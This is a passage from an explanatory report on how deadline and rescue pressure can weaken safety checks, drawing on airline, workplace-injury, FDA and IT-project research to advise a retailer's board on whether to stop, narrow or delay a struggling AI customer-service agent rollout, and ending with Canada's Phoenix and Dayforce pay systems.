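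Security chiefs also say they are slowing rollouts down. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals, 98% of whom said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope. Of all respondents, 77% described moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny, and 21% described significant delays or reduced scope. The survey's publisher, Apono, sells access controls, and the respondents were partly describing their own influence. But if even half of the respondents are right, many security teams can resist pressure to launch.

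Apono's survey also shows why cause and effect are hard to separate here. A six-week security review can make a rollout late. A researcher who later found that late rollouts had gone through more reviews might conclude that lateness makes teams careful, when the reviews had caused the lateness.

Cancellations would count against the prediction's second link, that organisations continue struggling projects. If organisations cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, as Gartner predicts, many boards will have ended a rescue or chosen not to attempt one. Some teams might still have cut testing for months before cancellation, so the number of cancellations alone wouldn't show whether the fourth link had failed.

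### Airlines, factories and drug reviews

Researchers have better evidence about pressure and safety in industries that have kept records for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. In simplified form, Rose's model was

$$\text{expected accidents} = \text{flights} \times e^{\,a - 0.97m}$$

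Here $m$ is the airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The term $a$ covers other influences on risk, such as the calendar year and the length of flights. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more accidents, so this result isn't convincing by itself.

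Bad management might also make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe. To account for this, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years and found a larger and more precisely estimated effect. Permanently bad management can't explain that result, because it would be present in the airline's good years too.

The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same increase in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents at small carriers, but there was no clear effect at large ones. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference firmly. Less serious incidents, which are more common, also fell at small airlines as profits rose. At large airlines, reported incidents rose with profits, though careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong. Rose had no good measure of maintenance or training, so the study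 links poor finances to accidents but doesn't show what the airlines cut.

Later research found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. Risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, and fell by about 7% for every 10% that results differed from the target in either direction. Airlines doing much worse than usual were therefore among the safest, whereas under Rose's model they would be among the most dangerous.

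If Madsen's pattern also holds for agent rollouts, an auditor should worry most about projects that can still narrowly meet their deadline. The retailer's team has four weeks for nine weeks of checks, so a few cuts could let it launch the agent on 1 October. A team that is a year behind has less to gain from skipping tests, because it would miss its deadline anyway.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel also found that workplace injuries were more common near a target. They studied US companies that had met stock analysts' earnings forecasts or beaten them by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had shown that such companies often adjust their results to reach the forecast. Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the injury rate at these companies was about 12% higher than at others. *Unearthing the Negative Consequences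 of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) puts the increase at 5 to 15% and reports that the study covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee had produced more. This suggests that some companies spent less on training and supervision, while others made people work faster or longer. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so discretionary spending is only a rough substitute.

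The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Pressure to hit a target may therefore do less damage when someone defends the checks or when dropping them is expensive. This is a reason for the retailer to give its head of risk real power to stop the launch.

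Caskey and Ozel identified the companies under pressure by their results, which makes the 12% harder to interpret. A company that missed its forecast by one cent was probably under just as much pressure, but it was in the comparison group. The difference may therefore partly reflect what companies did to hit the target rather than how pressure affects every company with a target. A study that looked for shortcuts only in rollouts that launched on time would have the same problem.

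UCLA Anderson Review also describes research from 2020 that found workplace safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, which freed the companies from pressure to satisfy stock analysts. But the new owners had another reason to improve safety, because they wanted a clean record when they sold the companies.

Research on drug approvals comes closest to isolating the effect of a deadline. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees and in return promised to decide on most applications by a set date. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label.

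Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed these findings and pointed out mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed many more. The original study found problems with 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. After the corrections, the figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

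Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few errors could matter a lot. If three of the 13 had no serious problem, and three more of the 226 others did, the shares would be 11% and 6%. Chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size.

Another possible explanation is that some drugs are harder to evaluate. A drug with ambiguous trial results probably takes longer to review, which pushes its approval closer to the deadline, and it may also be more likely to cause harm later. It would be fairer to compare it with a drug approved a few weeks after the deadline, because both reviews were long but only one finished just in time.

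Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the subject in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and found that FDA decisions pile up just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised that paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so the researchers and the agency never settled their disagreement.

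Each of these studies matches only part of the retailer's situation. The drug reviewers had deadlines even when a review was going well, and Rose's airlines had poor finances but no launch date. Caskey and Ozel's companies had both a target and a date, but the harm was to their own workers. The studies make it more plausible that pressure can weaken safety, but they don't show that it usually does. If rescue pressure raised agent incidents by 12%, the increase Caskey and Ozel found for injuries, 100 incidents would become 112. An auditor who looked at a single late rollout couldn't detect that difference.

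### How a study could separate the explanations

To test rescue pressure against rival explanations, researchers would need to know when each rollout received bad news and when its controls changed. Companies already have much of this information in dated project plans, test logs and access records. The sample would have to include successful rollouts and ones the board cancelled, as well as those that ended in an incident.

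Suppose researchers followed 600 rollouts and half of them fell behind. They could use Rose's method and compare each rollout with its own earlier record. The invented figures below show the share of due checks that teams dropped or cut back without reducing the risk.

| | Before the first bad news | After the first bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fell behind | 10% | 28% |
| Rollouts on schedule, at the same stages | 8% | 14% |

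Late and punctual rollouts both dropped more checks as their launches approached. The share of checks dropped rose by 18 percentage points in the late rollouts and by 6 in the punctual ones, so being late might explain the 12-point difference. If general haste were the only cause, both groups would have started high, perhaps at 25%, and stayed there. If competition were the cause, both would have risen soon after a rival's launch. The researchers could test for fatigue by checking whether approvals became careless as the number of requests grew, including in projects that were on time.

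This comparison could still mislead. Thorough testing finds faults, and fixing them makes a project late, so the late group might contain the more careful teams. To avoid this, researchers could look for delays that had nothing to do with how a team worked. For example, if a payment company postpones its new software by six weeks, every retailer waiting for it falls behind, however careful the retailer's testers are.

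Rollouts with a postponed launch would provide another test. If rescue pressure caused the cuts, teams should resume many of the dropped checks once they have more time. If they spend the extra weeks adding features and leave the checks undone, the old date probably wasn't the main reason for dropping them.

Reviewers would also have to judge whether each cut left the risk in place. To avoid hindsight bias, they shouldn't know whether the rollout was late or whether it later had an incident.

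The study would need more rollouts to measure harm than to measure shortcuts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many rollouts in each:

$$n \approx \frac{7.8 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in the two groups. If 30% of late rollouts and 20% of on-time ones dropped a major test, the researchers would need about 290 rollouts in each group, so a sample of 600 would be enough. If serious incidents occurred in 5% of rollouts that dropped a test and 2% of those that kept it, they would need about 585 in each group, or nearly 1,200 altogether.

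Collecting that many would be difficult if companies could refuse. If only 8% agreed, as in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' study of cost overruns, and each supplied one rollout, researchers would have to ask nearly 15,000 companies. Those that agreed would probably have better records and fewer shortcuts than the rest. A regulator that could demand the records would need to contact far fewer companies and could include those that would have refused.

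## Deciding whether to stop, shrink or delay a struggling rollout

By mid-September the retailer's board knows that its agent uses a senior clerk's login and that a launch on 1 October would skip several weeks of checks. To decide what to do, the board can find out the project's true status, give the decision to people who didn't start the project, list the options, choose one, and write down what would justify reversing that choice.

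These steps draw on research into de-escalation, which means stopping a failing project or changing its direction or scope. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, asked 42 information systems auditors about twelve factors that might turn a project around, and found none that always worked. In most cases senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants triggered the change. Auditors may remember more of the cases where auditors mattered, but the result suggests that a board shouldn't wait for the project team to propose stopping.

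*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the process of pulling back from a troubled project into four phases, based on a study of the baggage system at Denver's new airport. People recognise the problem, re-examine the earlier choice, look for an alternative and carry out an exit.

Denver planned to open its new airport in October 1993 but did not order the $175.6 million airport-wide computerised baggage system until April 1992. *Cutting Your Losses* describes a test in April 1994 that the city invited reporters to watch. The system was supposed to move 7,000 bags, but so much went wrong that the city halted the test, and the reporters saw clothes lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely and at first insisted on seeing the system work. But the delay was costing $1 million a day, and he eventually ordered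 a manual system of tugs and carts, which an outside consultant had endorsed. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, with a reduced automated system in one concourse and manual handling in the other two.

The city needed to open the airport, and carts were enough for that, but it spent months trying to fix the baggage system. The retailer could make the same mistake by asking only how to get the whole agent ready by 1 October.

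### Establish the true status

The retailer's head of risk can work out most of the project's status from the test log, a list of what the agent can currently access and a checked sample of settled conversations. The board also needs someone outside the team to estimate the remaining work.

An outside reviewer helps only if they are independent. *Cutting Your Losses* also covers Taurus, a London Stock Exchange project to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. In August 1991 the consultancy Coopers & Lybrand, which had a partner overseeing the project full time, reviewed Taurus and concluded that it was still feasible. In late 1992 the exchange's chief executive, Peter Rawlins, hired a different firm, Andersen Consulting. Andersen concluded in an eight-page report that the design was still incomplete three years after building had begun, and that the project needed about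 three more years.

Rawlins then asked Coopers to look again, expecting the board to dismiss Andersen's findings if Coopers disagreed. Coopers largely confirmed them, and the exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993 after spending over £80 million. The second review took about a month, which is a long time for the retailer, but a reviewer could check one narrow claim, such as whether the refund tests cover the current version of the agent, in a day or two.

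### Give the decision to someone else

Staw's explanation of escalation implies that people who didn't start a project should find it easier to stop it. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation instead of a laboratory and found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and later ones. The same study found no support for another common recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure.

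*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques in an experiment. The most effective were making bad outcomes less threatening to the decision maker, setting minimum targets in advance, and judging people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option was not among the most effective, perhaps because someone committed to a project can easily list many advantages.

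The accountability finding, about how to judge people, now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication in 2021 by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who made a second attempt with a stronger version of the technique. Their study was about accountability, so it isn't evidence against minimum targets.

The retailer's whole board approved the agent in January, so no director is entirely independent of it. The board could still give the decision to two directors who had little to do with the proposal, with advice from the head of risk. The project director and chief executive should supply evidence but not vote.

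It also helps if the people who started the project can accept the decision without humiliation. Webb called Denver's manual system a backup, so the city never had to admit that the system was permanent. Rawlins offered to take the blame for Taurus and resigned on the day the exchange announced the cancellation. A company that requires a resignation every time it stops a project will probably stop very few, so the retailer's board should tell the project director now that they won't lose their job for recommending a delay.

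### List more than two options

A late project can look like a choice between launching and giving up, but the retailer has at least five options.

| Option | What the retailer would do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the project and keep using clerks | Finishing would cost more than the agent is likely to save |
| Narrow the task | Launch on 1 October without refunds | The team has tested the rest of the agent properly |
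| Cut the access | Keep refunds, but return to the restricted account and its £100 limit | The agent usually works, but one mistake could be very expensive |
| Delay | Launch everything in mid-November | The missing checks could change the decision |
| Continue as planned | Launch everything on 1 October with checks unfinished | Failures would be cheap and easy to reverse |

A team can shrink a rollout and delay the rest. Suppose the agent settles 45% of conversations, and refunds account for 10 of those 45 percentage points. Launching without refunds would keep 35 points, or about 78% of the benefit, and the chief executive could still announce a launch on 1 October. The team would have to remove the agent's access to the payment system and check that the agent works without it. The team could add refunds in November.

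### Weigh six weeks of delay against an early launch

If the board wants to launch with refunds, it has to decide how much more testing is worth paying for. The following figures are invented, but the retailer could replace them with its own.

Suppose the team has fixed the fault that sent refunds to the wrong customers, and the new version has passed 50 test runs. The fault had appeared in 9 of 200 earlier runs, or 4.5%. If the fix had done nothing, all 50 runs would still pass about 10% of the time ($0.955^{50} \approx 0.10$).

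The board can launch on 1 October or delay for six weeks. In the first week of a delay, the team would do 250 more runs, bringing the total to 300. It would spend the other five weeks fixing any problems found in those runs and retesting. Each week of delay costs £9,200, half in lost savings and half in wages, so six weeks would cost about £55,000.

After the 50 clean runs, the head of risk thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent still fails one task in 100, and otherwise expects almost no failures. At 10,000 tasks a day, the faulty agent would fail 100 times a day. If staff took 30 days to notice and stop it, it would fail 3,000 times. The 250 extra runs have a $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or 92%, chance of exposing this fault before launch. On average, the extra testing therefore prevents

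$$0.20 \times 0.92 \times 3{,}000 \approx 550$$

failures. If each failure costs £100, preventing them saves £55,000, which is the cost of the delay. This is where the answer flips.

| Cost of one failure | Average loss prevented | Is a six-week delay worth £55,000? |
|---|---|---|
| £10 (a second conversation with a clerk) | £5,500 | No |
| £50 (a refund the retailer can't recover) | £27,500 | No |
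| £100 | £55,000 | Break-even |
| £200 (a lost refund and a lost customer) | £110,000 | Yes |

The board can do better than either choice by approving only the first week, and the other five only if a test fails. It would need those five weeks with a probability of $0.20 \times 0.92$, or 18.4%, so the average cost in pounds is

$$9{,}200 + 0.184 \times 46{,}000 \approx 17{,}700$$

A shorter delay that finds the same faults as the full delay is worthwhile whenever a failure costs more than about £32. Before debating the full delay, a board should therefore ask how soon the most informative test could finish.

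The answer also depends on how quickly staff can stop the agent. If they noticed the fault in three days instead of 30, the extra testing would prevent only 55 failures on average, and the six-week delay would break even only if each failure cost about £1,000. Good monitoring can therefore justify an earlier launch, but only if it works as quickly as the team believes.

The 20% is a judgement, and the answer is sensitive to it. At 5%, the six-week delay would break even at about £400 per failure. If the project director and the head of risk disagree about this probability, the board should look at the answers from both estimates. The disagreement matters only if those answers lead to different choices.

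### When the average is a poor guide

The calculation treats 3,000 failures costing £50 each as equivalent to one loss of £150,000. That is reasonable for losses the retailer can easily absorb, but not for one that could close the company.

Suppose the team could replace the senior clerk's login with a restricted account by delaying the launch for two weeks, at a cost of £18,400. If it keeps the login, there is a 1 in 300 chance that criminals trick the agent into paying 5,000 refunds of £1,000 before anyone stops them. That would cost £5 million, so the average loss is £5 million divided by 300, or about £16,700. On average, keeping the login is about £1,700 cheaper than delaying the launch.

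Few boards should accept that saving. The retailer launches this agent once, so it can't spread the £5 million over 300 launches. The probability is also little more than a guess, and if it were 1 in 100, the average loss would be £50,000. More test runs would hardly improve the estimate, because the team took its test requests from ordinary customers. As with the extreme cost overruns described earlier, a few rare cases can account for most of the average, and a short record may contain none of them.

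The board should ask what the worst plausible loss is and whether the retailer could survive it. If it couldn't, the cheapest remedy is usually to limit the loss. For example, the payment system could refuse to let the agent pay out more than £5,000 a day in total. Even if criminals controlled the agent for 30 days, they could take no more than £150,000. Setting this limit might take an afternoon, and it would also limit losses from attacks that nobody had thought to test for.

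### What excessive caution costs

In the example, there is an 80% chance that the agent is fine, in which case a retailer that delays for six weeks spends £55,000 on unnecessary repairs. A retailer that always chose the longest delay would waste money on most of its launches. Nor could it wait for certainty, because no number of clean runs can show that an agent will never fail, so it would never launch.

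The calculation also leaves out the clerks' own mistakes. If clerks get 2% of refunds wrong and the faulty agent would get only 1% wrong, delaying the launch means more wrong refunds. The board needs the clerks' error rate, which many companies have probably never measured. It should also compare how many customers a single mistake can affect, since a clerk who misreads a policy affects a few dozen customers a day, while an agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

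Delay can even weaken the evidence from testing, because the provider may withdraw the model in the meantime and the retailer would have to run the tests again. A mid-November launch would also come just before the busiest shopping weeks of the year, when fewer clerks are free to take over if something goes wrong.

### Record what would reverse the choice

Suppose the board decides to launch on 1 October without refunds. Its minutes should record the evidence it relied on, who made the decision, and results that would change it in either direction. For example:

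- The team may add refunds once the final version has passed 300 runs on the restricted account.
- The head of risk will switch the agent off if it changes the wrong customer's order twice in one week.
- If refunds haven't passed their tests by 31 January, the company will stop working on them.

Without the first condition, a temporary cut can become permanent through neglect, even after the agent has become good enough to handle refunds. The last condition matters because a project can recover and still not be worth finishing. Pan and colleagues studied a project at a British utility that went out of control, drifted and then recovered, but management later abandoned it after demand suddenly fell. The researchers also suspect that Denver's four phases fit large projects better than small ones, so the retailer may have to return to an earlier step.

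### Protections to set before trouble starts

A stopping rule is easier to agree on early in a rollout, when everybody expects to meet it, than later. Simonson and Staw's result on minimum targets supports setting one early. In *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation*, Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012) ran an experiment with 349 IT professionals and found that very difficult and very specific budget and schedule goals could both limit escalation.

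The experiment doesn't show that a tight deadline is a safe way to control a rollout, because it examined people's willingness to continue a project, not whether they would cut its tests. Phoenix's executives kept to a very specific budget by removing functions and testing. It is safer to set a date by which the project must pass its tests or stop than a date by which it must launch.

Teams can evade a stopping rule by granting exceptions. An exception is sometimes right, for instance when a test failed because the payment company's system was down. But each exception should come from someone outside the project, expire on a fixed date, and appear in the next report to the board. If the board has granted three exceptions to the same rule, it should either enforce the rule or acknowledge that the rule is no longer in force.

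A protected testing budget would stop the project director from using testers' time for unfinished features. The head of risk could control the money, and the launch date could move back automatically whenever testing starts late. None of the de-escalation experiments above tested this arrangement. The case for it comes mainly from projects like Phoenix, where earlier problems cut into testing. A team could use up the budget on easy tests, so the plan should specify the test cases and the number of runs.

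The evidence for independent go-live reviews is somewhat better, since auditors and consultants triggered many of the changes that Keil and Robey recorded. But a review can come too early or rely on interviewees the project picked, as happened with Phoenix. The retailer's audit committee should therefore hire the reviewer, let them choose whom to interview, and schedule the review after the final tests.

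The agent's access can also expand in stages. It might begin by answering questions, then pay refunds of up to £20, with the limit rising to £100 only after someone outside the team has checked 300 refunds and found them correct. This limits the damage while the retailer gathers evidence from real customers. Direct evidence on how well this works for agents is scarce, but the reasoning is the same as for a pilot. Teams that evade the check usually do so by raising the limit after a set time, such as two weeks, even if nobody has checked the refunds.

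Finally, the retailer needs a tested way to switch the agent off and enough people to take over its work. The agent handles 45% of 10,000 conversations a day, so switching it off would return 4,500 a day to the clerks. At six minutes each, those conversations would take 450 hours, which would require about 56 extra clerks on eight-hour shifts.

Canada's experience with its Phoenix pay system shows why the retailer should keep enough clerks to process refunds without the agent until it has worked well for several months. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), the government eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions in its departments and created 550 positions at a new pay centre, only 460 of them for pay advisers. The retailer should also practise this by switching the agent off for an hour on a busy day, which would show what happens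 to refunds that the agent has started but not finished.

### Dayforce as a current test

Ten years after the Phoenix launch, Canada is replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. In its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, promises most of the protections described above. Three organisations will try the system in 2027 before it expands in waves. Before each launch, staff will compare its results with existing pay over several pay periods, and managers will use objective measures to decide whether to proceed. The department is also designing a way to return to the old systems, an option the Phoenix rollout lacked.

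The March 2026 audit concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate, timely pay and value for money. But it found slow progress in simplifying pay rules and a backlog of about 233,000 pay transactions, whose errors could carry over into Dayforce. The preliminary estimate of 4.2 billion Canadian dollars did not include what departments would spend on moving to the new system.

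The auditors didn't examine testing, so this conclusion is little evidence about it. The audit period also ended in September 2025, before the schedule changed. In January 2026 the department decided that every organisation would move by March 2031 instead of 2034, to limit the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, clear the backlog and train staff, and that the government had to manage these risks to avoid problems like those of Phoenix.

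The shorter schedule may not be a mistake, because running two systems creates its own opportunities for error and waiting leaves people with Phoenix for longer. The audit cites an earlier finding that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives a more reassuring average pay accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025. The two figures may be compatible. If each of 26 paydays a year were 98.4% accurate and errors were independent, about 34% of employees would have at least one error during the year.

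There is also no clear evidence of rescue pressure, since the government gave a different reason for the change and the project had not obviously fallen behind. The department acknowledges that compressing the schedule makes the project more likely to exceed its cost or time estimates. It says it might ask for more time or money instead of cutting the project's scope. The executives running Phoenix did not ask for either in 2012.

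An earlier stage of the project shows how an exception can weaken a stopping rule. Before committing to Dayforce, the department ran a nine-month study of whether the government could adopt it. The *Final advisory report* (2026) by Public Services and Procurement Canada's internal auditors describes two thresholds for recommending further investment, one for the overall score and one for the system's readiness. An "insufficient" score would breach a threshold only if there was no validated plan to fix the problem within a reasonable time. The exception makes sense because a fixable fault shouldn't end a large project. But a determined team can nearly always produce a plan, so the rule may never stop a project.

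The internal auditors confirmed that the system had met the readiness threshold, but they couldn't verify the overall score because some of the supporting results lacked clear criteria or records. Senior officials had approved the assessment criteria for 8 of the study's 17 parts only verbally, and the project team had lost the version of the risk log it used to analyse strategic risks. The study also averaged risk ratings, which can hide a serious risk. If nine risks score 1 and the tenth scores 5, the average is 1.4. The study labelled one group of risks "High" when it should have been "Extreme", and gave another group a label that was too severe. The auditors still considered the study a valuable foundation for planning.

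*Government moves forward with Dayforce*, from PIPSC, a union of federal professionals, objects that the study had rated the government's ability to operate the system as "insufficient". But the government was only deciding whether to keep building and testing Dayforce, and a weak result is less alarming at that stage than just before the system starts paying people.

Public Services and Procurement Canada began testing with real employee data in June 2026. The pay comparisons before the first launches in 2027 will test its promises better than any plan. If the comparisons reveal serious errors and the department postpones the launch, the protections will have worked under pressure. If it shortens the comparisons to a single pay period, or proceeds because it has a plan to fix the errors later, it will repeat part of what went wrong with Phoenix.
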